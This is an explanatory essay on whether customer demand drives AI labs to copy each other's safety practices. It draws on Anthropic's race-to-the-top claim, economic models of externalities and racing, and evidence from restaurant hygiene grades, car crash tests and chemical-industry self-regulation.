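# Does buyer preference for safety-branded AI vendors push rivals to copy safety practices?

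## The race-to-the-top claim and the steps it depends on

In the AI industry, a race to the top is a claimed process in which one company's safety practices give it an advantage and its rivals adopt those practices to keep up. The phrase is associated mainly with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is also the clearest example of a safety-branded vendor, a seller whose public identity is based on being more careful than its competitors.

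Anthropic's leaders warn that advanced AI could do great harm, but they also build and sell it. They reconcile the two in large part through the idea of a race to the top. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, chief executive Dario Amodei argues that the way the company competes in the market can start such a race. Fortune (2025) reports that he contrasts this with a "race to the bottom", in which companies compete on release speed and neglect the risks.

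Anthropic is now a large commercial success that rivals can study and copy, whether or not its customers chose it for safety. PitchBook (2026) put its annual recurring revenue at $47 billion in June 2026. About 80 percent of its business came from enterprise customers (companies and other organisations), and more than 1,000 customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year.

### The claim as Anthropic's leaders make it

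The fullest statement of the claim comes from *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic released in late 2024. One co-founder argued that markets are pragmatic, so the more successful Anthropic becomes, the more reason other companies have to copy whatever made it successful, and that if real safety work made it successful, they will copy that. The speaker compared this to Anthropic building a seat belt and letting everyone else use the design. Another co-founder argued against the idea that a virtuous lab should be willing to fail nobly, because this leaves the important decisions to people who care less about safety.

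Dario Amodei said that other labs have an incentive to follow a lab's example on safety only if that lab shows it can do well on safety "without sacrificing competitiveness". Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he said Anthropic was under heavy commercial pressure and that its safety work made the pressure harder to bear. The strong form of the claim is therefore that a careful lab can win despite this added difficulty, and that its success changes what the other labs do.

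Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said customers do not want models that hallucinate (state made-up facts as true) or that are easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their rules). She said Anthropic often hears "We're going with Claude because we know it's safer" on sales calls, and that this puts market pressure on competitors too. Anthropic's official values, listed in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, include "Ignite a race to the top on safety", along with the assertion that "the market agrees".

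Anthropic's leaders also name channels other than customers, though, and customers are not the one they illustrate best. Dario Amodei listed the forces that lead rivals to follow as first the regulatory environment, then the kinds of people who want to work at different places, and then, "even sometimes", the views of customers.

Amodei's most detailed example, which doesn't mention customers, is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024), Amodei said Anthropic worked on interpretability for three or four years with no commercial application. Other companies then took it up, some because they found the work inspiring and some because they worried about looking less responsible than a competitor. Recruitment also helped. Amodei asked people who joined Anthropic because of interpretability to explain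 why to the places they had turned down, and interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere. Each time this happened, Amodei said, Anthropic lost an advantage and had to find a new one.

The other standard example is the frontier safety framework, a policy in which a lab links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dates from September 2023. It used if-then commitments: if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic (2026) discusses a revision that separated the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. The post describes the race to the top as the hope that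 announcing the RSP would encourage other labs to introduce similar policies. These might in time become voluntary industry standards or inform the law. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish such frameworks.

Anthropic wanted other companies to adopt the design from the start. One co-founder recalled that the company first looked to an outsider, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to work out the idea, because rivals would be less likely to adopt a policy from a competitor. Anthropic's current page for the policy still lists "exportable" among the qualities that risk governance should have. Dario Amodei cites the result as proof that the race works in practice. By his count, the three most prominent AI companies all had a framework within a few months. In this account too, one lab's announcement leads to another's, and buyers play no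 part.

Outside analysts divide the incentives in a similar way. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) name reputation, regulation and usefulness as companies' reasons for doing safety research. Under reputation they include the ability to attract both talent and customers. Because these incentives overlap, it is hard to tell which one led a company to adopt a practice. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that when several labs publish similar frameworks, shared regulatory pressure could explain the resemblance as well as Anthropic's example could.

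### From a buyer's preference to a rival's practice

To test whether customers in particular drive the process, it helps to break the customer channel into the six things that have to happen.

1. Buyers can observe safety. Someone in the purchasing company must be able to tell a careful vendor from a careless one, whether from independent tests, contract terms or experience with the product. Otherwise a vendor can advertise care without practising it.
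2. Buyers value the safety they observe. They have to want it for its own sake or for the losses it spares them.
3. Buyers shift spending because of it. The preference must be strong enough to outweigh differences in price and performance, which are often large and much easier to measure.
4. Rivals notice the lost sales and attribute them to safety. This is less automatic than it sounds. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), for instance, credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX largely to its early focus on enterprise customers. A competitor who agreed would hire more salespeople.
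5. Rivals copy the substance. Imitation is substantive when the rival's behaviour changes and nominal when the rival copies only the name or the document. A lab could publish a framework with thresholds so high that no model ever meets them.
6. The practice lasts, and it reaches the least careful lab. For a risk such as an engineered pandemic, one lab with weak safeguards may be enough to cause the harm, however good the others are. This is why Adler, in *Clear-Eyed AI*, warned in April 2025 against relying on a race to the top.

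Customer preference pushes rivals to copy a safety practice only if all six steps hold. That may be unlikely even when each step is likely. If, for illustration, each step has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all six hold is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. A practice can still spread by other routes. A legislature can require every lab to publish a framework that no customer asked for, and researchers can refuse to work at a lab whose clients are content.

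### Whose safety

The second step, that buyers value safety, is ambiguous because "safety" covers two kinds of practice. The first, buyer-protecting safety, mainly benefits the customer. One example is a low rate of hallucination, since a firm that relies on a contract clause the model invented bears the loss. Another is resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read, and the model follows them, perhaps by sending out the customer's files.

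Third-party safety mainly benefits people who are neither the buyer nor the vendor. It includes filters that stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, and tests before release for whether a model might act outside human control. One way to classify a practice is to ask who would be harmed if the vendor quietly dropped it. An insurance company that uses Claude to summarise claims is ordinarily no worse off if a stranger can get help with a pathogen from the same model.

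Sales pitches rarely separate safety that protects the buyer from safety that protects other people, and often the same technology does both. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that safety is a persuasive selling point because many enterprise customers think it is harder to push Claude past its guardrails. Kahn's examples of what a model without guardrails might produce are instructions for a bioweapon, company secrets and hate speech. Leaked secrets hurt the buyer, a bioweapon hurts strangers, and hate speech from a firm's chatbot embarrasses the firm and offends whoever reads it. Resistance to jailbreaks helps against all three, and customers can buy it simply as safety. Anthropic's executives appeal to this overlap. Dario Amodei spoke to Kahn of "synergies" between safety research and what businesses want, and added that "businesses value trust and reliability."

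The overlap is probably the best reason to think that customers could pay for third-party safety without meaning to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a good historical example from Delaney and colleagues. It began as a safety technique and turned out to make models more helpful. Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for January 2022 to July 2024, 39 percent dealt with improving human feedback. Only one concerned model organisms of misalignment, which are small, deliberate demonstrations of deception and similar behaviour in AI, and the researchers did not expect companies' incentive to do such work to grow much. Interpretability is an exception to this pattern, since it accounted for 24 percent of the papers at a time when, by Amodei's account, it had no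 commercial use.

But a vendor could provide one kind of safety without the other. If it trained a model to guard its customers' secrets but left out the filters for biology, most customers would never notice. The two kinds can also conflict, as when a filter against weapons blocks a drug company's legitimate questions about a virus. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a summary of a WIRED interview, quotes Amodei as saying that "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". That is surely right about hallucinations, but it doesn't establish whether the drug company would pay extra for the filter.

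### How a business comes to use a model

How a company buys AI affects what it can observe and how easily it can switch vendors. Some companies buy directly from the lab, through staff subscriptions or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. These buyers can run their own tests and negotiate their own terms. Others buy through a cloud provider where they already keep their data, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Kahn reports that Amazon, which committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, built Claude deeply into its cloud service, which helped drive business to Anthropic. This kind of convenience brings in revenue regardless of what customers think about safety.

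Many more people use a model inside an application that another company sells. Claude runs in the programming tool Cursor, a Figma design product and parts of Microsoft's Copilot. Here the application maker chooses the model, and its reasons may have little to do with safety. According to Kahn, Microsoft adopted Claude for Copilot because it was better at handling spreadsheets and presentations. The application maker's customers can still influence its choice. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that the company's clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt the model was more secure. Security in this sense mostly protects the buyer.

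Businesses also buy from several AI vendors. Figma chose Claude for its code-generation product and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features, so one firm may be rewarding a careful lab and a less careful one at the same time.

Dario Amodei nonetheless thinks the enterprise market is the right one for a safety-minded company. He told Kahn that consumer companies tend to rely on advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive, whereas business customers' interests are closer to Anthropic's own. This argument concerns harm to a product's users and does not obviously extend to people who never use it.

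### What different kinds of evidence can test

Economic models can test whether the steps in the chain are logically consistent. Given assumptions about what buyers see and what safeguards cost, the models show when competition raises or lowers safety, but researchers still have to check those assumptions against the actual market. The history of other industries can provide evidence on every step, because it includes real cases in which buyers could compare products on safety and manufacturers had years to respond. Where the danger fell mainly on the buyer, however, that evidence applies only to safety measures that protect buyers.

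Surveys of enterprise buyers provide some evidence of whether they value safety, and sometimes of which kind. But surveys measure stated preference, and a manager can tick a box marked "safety" without giving anything up. Choice experiments are a stricter test because participants have to give something up for safety, such as money or a more capable model. However, the participants are often individual users, and a corporate purchasing department may choose differently.

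Spending data show what buyers chose (their revealed preference) but not why. Kahn reports both that safety helps Anthropic sell and that Claude has won enterprise customers largely by outperforming rivals at the tasks those customers care about, especially coding. Revenue figures cannot separate the two effects. A sudden public controversy can partly separate them if it changes a vendor's reputation for safety while the product stays the same. Disputes over a single safeguard can show how buyers respond when protecting third parties inconveniences them.

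The dates when labs adopted each safety practice are relevant to whether they imitated one another, but dates alone show only the order of adoption. Evidence linking the copying to customers would ideally include a rival's own statement of its reasons, or at least show that it lost business and then changed its practice, with no new law in between. Practices that labs later weakened or abandoned are also informative, because a lab should lose business if it drops a safeguard that was winning customers.

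## What economic models predict about markets and AI safety

The standard economic account of product safety is fairly favorable to the race-to-the-top claim. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set it out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If a company and its customers both know how safe its product is, customers who prefer safer products will refuse dangerous ones or pay less for them. Unsafe releases also damage the company's reputation and make lawsuits and regulation more likely. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years therefore has a commercial reason to be careful.

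The account works only if buyers can judge how safe the product is and suffer when it fails. Askell and colleagues doubted that AI would meet either condition. Airline passengers cannot evaluate aviation software, and neural networks are even harder to evaluate because their own developers struggle to explain their decisions. Buyers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but this is a poor strategy if the first serious accident is irreversible. The second condition fails when a court buys biased software for pre-trial risk assessment, because the software harms defendants rather than the court.

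Very large harms are a further problem because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a lab is worth $100 billion, an accident that costs the world $10 trillion is no worse for its shareholders than one that costs $100 billion. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to such risks.

### Who pays for a safeguard

Suppose a vendor sells AI subscriptions per employee and is considering a safeguard against data leaks. For each subscription, the safeguard costs the vendor $2 and reduces the buyer's expected loss (the sum of each possible loss times its probability) by $3. A buyer who understands this will pay up to $3 for it. If the vendor charges $2.50 for it, the buyer and the vendor each gain 50 cents. A rival without the safeguard must either cut its price by 50 cents to keep the customer or add the safeguard and charge for it. Adding it is more profitable, so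 the rival copies it, which is a simple case of a race to the top.

Now suppose a filter against biological weapons also costs $2 per seat. It saves outsiders $50 in expected harm but the buyer only 10 cents. The buyer will pay at most 10 cents, so a vendor that installs the filter loses at least $1.90 per seat compared with a rival that leaves it out. The filter produces $50.10 of benefit for $2, yet neither the buyer nor the vendor has a financial reason to cover that cost. Economists call harm to people outside the sale a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

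A law that made the vendor or the buyer liable for the outsiders' losses would make them count the $50 when deciding on the sale. A buyer who cared enough about strangers, or about being seen to care, might also make up the missing $1.90.

A vendor might also keep the filter if the two kinds of safety overlap. If a single $2 system prevented both leaks and help with weapons, the buyer would pay for it just to prevent leaks. But if the vendor could save more than 10 cents a seat by removing the weapons part, it would profit from doing so.

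### When buyers cannot tell vendors apart

Even the leak safeguard may not sell if buyers cannot check for it. Suppose a seat is worth $20 to a buyer before any losses from leaks. A careful vendor spends $12 to provide the seat and a careless one spends $10, but the careless vendor's customers can expect to lose $3 per seat to leaks. Informed buyers would pay up to $20 for the careful product and $17 for the careless one. Buyers who cannot tell them apart, and who think half of all vendors are careful, will pay up to $18.50 for either. At that price, the careful vendor earns $6.50 per seat and the careless one earns $8.50.

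The careful vendor can therefore gain $2 per seat by quietly dropping the safeguard. As vendors do this, buyers come to expect carelessness and offer only $17. The safeguard disappears even though every buyer wanted it and it was worth $1 more than it cost. The usual remedy is information from a trusted outside source, such as independent safety ratings.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, studied how good that outside source has to be. Their model comes closest to the customer channel of those discussed here. Some users always adopt an AI product, and some never do. Others follow either a careful news outlet, which charges for its information and judges a developer correctly with probability q, or a careless one, which is free and no more accurate than a coin flip. Developers choose whether to build safe products,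 at an extra cost c, and earn b from each adoption. Users and developers tend to copy members of their own group who are doing better.

These payoffs imply a simple condition. Safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only if

x(2q − 1)b > c,

where x is the share of users who follow the careful outlet. The other users treat safe and unsafe developers alike, so they give no one a reason to be safe. With b = 0.4, q = 0.9 and c = 0.1, which are among the values Correia da Fonseca and colleagues used, about 31 percent of users must follow the careful outlet. If safety costs twice as much, the figure rises to about 63 percent. If the outlet is right only 60 percent of the time, safety does not pay even when every user follows it.

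In the simulations, the share of safe developers often rose and fell in cycles. When most developers were safe, users saw little point in paying for information and adopted everything. Unsafe developers then did well until enough users resumed checking. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran one version of the model from more than a million starting points, and 38.6 percent of cases ended with no safe developers and no users adopting.

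The cost of checking matters just as much when customers deal with the same developer repeatedly. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, a user who checks every time and leaves after a bad result gives developers a strong incentive to be safe. Over ten rounds, with the paper's standard values and a small fine for unsafe conduct, a safe developer earns an average of 3.5 per round from such a user and an unsafe one earns about 0.4. When each check cost the user little, all developers soon became safe. When it cost an eighth of the benefit of using a safe product, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at a quarter of the benefit both safety and adoption collapsed.

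Users might save effort by relying on a regulator to check vendors for them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) shows in a model that users can bring about safe development by basing their trust on how effective regulators are, provided regulation does not cost too much.

These results support the idea that buyers can push vendors to copy rivals' safety practices when the defects are ones buyers can easily find. For example, a law firm can test an AI system for invented citations on its own documents. But the harm in the models of Correia da Fonseca and Bashir falls on the user, who has a reason to look for it. A buyer has much less reason to pay for a check on whether an AI system would help a stranger make a weapon. The researchers also built their models so that developers copy whatever earns more, so the models cannot show that real labs would recognise safety as the reason for a rival's success.

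### Safety in the AI supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much safety results when an AI provider's customers build its model into their own products and everyone maximises profit. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider suffers no direct loss.

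The players move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm negotiates its access fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and their combined output determines prices.

The players look ahead, so the provider chooses its safety training with the later fees in mind.

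A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/N^β,

where N is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the model. The term a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training, b is the size of the avoidable safety cost, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it. If b is 8 and β is 0.5, for instance, 4 units of data leave an avoidable cost of 4, 16 units leave 2, and 64 units leave 1. The firm's own data count in full towards N, while the provider's data count for less because they fit the firm's task less closely.

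Each firm has a target for N and adds whatever the provider has left undone. As long as the provider's work falls short of that target, additional work by the provider saves the firms money but doesn't change how safe the final product is. The product becomes safer only if the provider goes beyond the target.

Competition leads each firm to aim for more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with lower safety costs can take sales from its rivals, and it gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole does not. By Tsoy's formulas, five firms with moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) would each aim for about 1.5 times the amount of safety data that maximises industry profit when β is 1.

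That is overinvestment only in terms of industry profit. In the same example, the firms fall slightly short of the level that would be best for profits and consumers' economic benefit combined, even without counting direct harm to consumers from accidents. Adding competitors lowers the firms' safety target, because competition also reduces the profits from which they fund safety.

The provider, by contrast, earns a return on safety only through access fees, which it negotiates after paying for the training. Suppose some safety work would cost the provider $6 million and save ten customers $1 million each. If bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, it recovers only $5 million, so it does not do the work. Together, the customers would gladly cover the $1 million shortfall, but each one negotiates alone. Tsoy therefore finds that the provider may underinvest in safety. But the provider's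 work benefits every customer at once, so if there are enough customers, it may do so much that they add no safety work of their own.

Tsoy's result supports part of Anthropic's case. A lab can earn money from safety even when it bears none of the cost of accidents, because its customers will pay to avoid those costs. Larger fines for accidents strengthen the effect by raising b. But a firm considers harm to other people only if that harm leads to a penalty for the firm or damages its reputation. Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data.

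Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it cannot show one lab imitating another. An appendix sketches a version with several providers, but firms and providers pair up before anyone chooses a level of safety. No provider can therefore win a customer by being safer, which is how a race to the top is supposed to start. The other providers only give a firm a fallback in bargaining, which lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. The result might be different if firms could compare providers' safety before choosing one, but Tsoy does not analyse that case.

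### Racing against rivals

Labs also compete to be first. Askell and colleagues point out that if first place is worth much more than second, a lab can improve its chances of winning by moving money from safety to speed. This worsens its rivals' chances and gives them a reason to do the same. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces together have made safety failures expensive for the companies. They also acknowledge that late entrants often do better than pioneers, which would weaken the pressure to cut spending on safety.

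Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, turn the race into a game between two developers. A safe developer pays extra and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing extra and moves at a higher speed, s, but if it wins there is a probability p that a disaster wipes out everything it has gained. When the prize for winning is large, there are three possible outcomes:

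- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), developers end up choosing safety without any outside pressure.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), developers would be better off if all of them were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone.
- If p is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, and it spreads.

If an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the dilemma zone runs from a 33 percent to a 78 percent chance of disaster. Leading by example does not help in this zone. When Han and colleagues tested a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move, the zone's boundaries did not change.

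Rewards can help under certain conditions. In the model, a safe developer can reward another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff, which raises the other's speed by g and lowers its own by h. A rewarding developer then has the edge over an unsafe one if

p > 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s).

This improves on ordinary safe behaviour only when the reward adds more speed (g) than giving it takes away (h). With s = 1.5, g = 3 and h = 1.5, the threshold falls from 78 percent to 44 percent. If g and h are equal, it stays at 78 percent. Where the risk is so high that developers would act safely anyway, the reward only speeds up development. Where the risk is below the dilemma zone, unsafe development remains the norm. Rewarders also stay rare, because a safe developer does better by accepting rewards without giving any.

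The rewards in this model come from rival developers, but customers could in principle provide them too. Their money can pay for computing power and staff, and unlike rivals, customers don't slow themselves down in the race by spending it. Their spending would favour safety only if they paid a lab more because it is safe. If they choose an AI system for its coding ability, a careless lab with an equally good system benefits just as much.

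The model probably understates risks to outsiders, because in it the unsafe winner bears the disaster. A developer that expects others to bear most of the damage would act as though p were lower. Detection is also a problem, as it was for buyers. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private inspectors to the race and finds that they deter unsafe development only if they are likely enough to catch it.

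*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Responding to an opponent is at least a precondition for imitation. But the effect of falling behind complicates the race-to-the-top claim, which requires the careful lab to get ahead commercially. If labs behave like these participants, the careful lab's success could make the losing labs less careful.

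More competitors do not necessarily improve safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more labs shifts those resources towards speed.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses AI to make intimate images of a person without consent, for example, the victim suffers harm that the product's price does not reflect. A lab that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Liability could correct some of this, but it is unclear how courts would divide responsibility among the developer, the company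 that built the application and the user.

Even so, Bengio and colleagues note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although there is little evidence of how well these work long term. Profit-seeking alone does not easily explain such measures when they mainly protect outsiders. Askell and colleagues treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case, since the people who run and staff companies also care about what their products do.

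### What should spread through customers

Together, the models imply that customer pressure will spread a practice among vendors if it saves customers more than it costs and they can check it cheaply. The table applies this to some common practices. These predictions cover only customer pressure, and a law could spread any of the practices.

| Practice | Who mainly benefits | Can the buyer check it? | Should customers spread it? |
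|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hallucinations | Buyer | Yes, by testing the model on its own work | Yes |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Buyer | Partly, with expert testers | Yes, once testing is affordable |
| Zero data retention (the vendor keeps no copy of prompts or outputs) | Buyer | Partly, through contracts and audits | Yes |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Buyer and outsiders | Partly | Only as far as the buyer's own risk justifies |
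| Filters against weapons misuse | Outsiders | Rarely | No |
| Tests for loss of control | Mostly outsiders | Rarely | No |

The models also predict that a lab that loses contracts over data protection will improve its terms soon afterwards, without waiting for a new law, but that labs will adopt weapons filters and loss-of-control tests after legislation, the threat of liability, bad publicity or pressure from staff. If large customers left a lab because it had weakened its biology filter, that would be strong evidence against the externality argument, or at least a sign that buyers care about strangers more than these models assume.

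If markets follow the cycles in the models of Correia da Fonseca and Bashir, even safety measures that protect buyers would probably slip after a long period without incidents, as customers stop checking, and recover after a well-publicised failure. The race models give a reason to watch the labs that are losing. If customers drive a race to the top, a lab that falls behind a careful competitor would probably add safeguards, including costly ones. If the pressure to catch up is stronger, the lab would probably cut testing time and drop the safeguards that its customers will not miss.

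## What happened in other industries when buyers could see safety

Economic models predict that sellers will copy a safety practice if buyers can check it easily and benefit from it. Los Angeles County created roughly these conditions in January 1998, when it began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene. The county had inspected kitchens for years, but customers did not see the results. Then a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county's supervisors voted for grade cards.

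### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

A restaurant starts each inspection with 100 points and loses a fixed number for each violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the grade card shows the numerical score instead of a letter. Once a city within the county adopted the rule, its restaurants had to post their cards where customers could see them.

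Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) combined inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grade cards, restaurants that became cleaner did not earn more. With compulsory cards, revenue rose 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Revenue rose only 0.7 percent at restaurants with a B and fell 1 percent at those with a C. Average inspection scores rose 5.3 percent after adjusting for changes in the scoring rules. Restaurant prices in the area also fell relative to other regions, which tentatively suggests that competition became tougher as hygiene improved.

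So careful restaurants gained nothing until an outsider graded everyone. Scores rose by 3.9 percent in cities that had not yet adopted the rule, where restaurants received a card but could choose whether to show it. That looks promising for voluntary disclosure, although the owners may have improved because they expected the rule to reach them soon.

Higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors were probably overlooking a violation so that these restaurants would not get a B. To check whether hygiene had improved, they used hospital records and estimated that compulsory cards reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent. This became the study's most influential result, and officials elsewhere cited it when they introduced their own grades.

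The evidence that restaurant hygiene grade cards reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles County has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the cards were introduced and was fading as they came in. The main cause appears to have been contamination at a single egg ranch. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles County, but by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent benefit.

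In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. A further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, adds two earlier years of data, and the effect disappears.

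Ho and colleagues did not re-test the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers rewarded high grades and that restaurants earned more of them, but not that fewer people became ill. Conditions also favoured buyer pressure, because diners bore the harm themselves, public inspectors did the measuring, and the county could close a restaurant that failed badly.

Where customers see a grade also affects how much they use it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, where the city's hygiene scores were already public. Posting the scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive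 another.

### Car crash tests

The evidence that ratings improved the product itself is stronger for cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, began rating new cars in frontal crash tests in 1995. Insurers pay for many crash injuries, so they have little reason to want a car rated safer than it is.

*Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) reports that manufacturers substantially redesigned more models in 1995 than was usual before or afterwards, which suggests they were preparing for tests they knew were coming. Among cars designed before 1995, newer designs did no better in the tests than older ones, but after 1995 results improved steadily with each later design year.

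The study then uses records of fatal crashes from 1991 to 2011 to check whether the redesigned cars protected people on the road. Many head-on collisions killed only one of the two drivers, which makes it possible to estimate how much each car's design mattered after allowing for weight, seatbelts, drink-driving and the driver's characteristics. Death rates followed the same pattern as the test results, with no trend across cars redesigned before 1995 and a decline across those redesigned later. Improved design reduced driver deaths in head-on collisions by an estimated 10 percent, about a fifth of the total decline over the period.

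A newer IIHS test, in which only the front corner on the driver's side strikes the barrier, also seems to predict outcomes in real crashes. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says Small Overlap Front Crash Rating Program Saving Lives* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The estimate comes from the institute, which has an interest in showing that its tests work.

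Some evidence suggests that buyers noticed the ratings. In a survey of car dealers, *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, 77 percent of Subaru dealers but only 12 percent of Jeep dealers reported that customers had mentioned the company's recent crash-test performance. Sales of the Subaru Forester, which had done well, rose 14 percent from the week before the results to the week after, while sales of the Jeep Patriot fell 2 percent. These changes are consistent with buyers responding to the ratings, but they are weak evidence because they cover only one week of sales after the results, at dealers who chose to report them.

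These studies show something closer to a full race to the top than anything in the restaurant data. Buyers could see the difference and seem to have cared about it, and manufacturers changed the cars themselves rather than their marketing. But the process began when an outside body announced a test and the whole industry prepared for it, not when a careful manufacturer set an example. Federal safety standards had also set a legal minimum since 1968, so no manufacturer could compete by leaving out basic safety features.

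The frontal crash tests measure how well a car protects the people inside it, who are usually the buyer and the buyer's family, but not what the car does to a pedestrian.

Even this success was slow to reach the road. According to IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer*, 23 years after the original frontal test was introduced, only 64 percent of cars on American roads had a good rating in it, because people keep old cars. Safety improvements in AI could reach users much faster, since a vendor can replace the model behind a product for all its customers in a day.

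### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried to improve safety without an outside grader. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices for areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

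The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. For example, a company promised "ongoing" reductions in waste but decided for itself how large they should be. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

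King and Lenox could check the results because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of product. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and by some estimates they improved more slowly.

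Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could report real progress that the programme did not cause. Similarly, if an AI lab's models become harder to misuse after it publishes a safety framework, the framework may not be the reason, because models from labs without one may be improving too.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out two weaknesses in King and Lenox's analysis: few companies joined or left during the study, which made the programme's effect hard to isolate, and the data on plants' output were unreliable. Their later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used data from 3,278 plants and methods meant to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They still estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution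 by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. A different statistical method gave only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

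One plausible explanation for the contrast is that an explosion harms the company itself, by destroying its equipment, injuring its workers and stopping production, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If that is right, the programme helped companies do what already served their interests and did little for outsiders.

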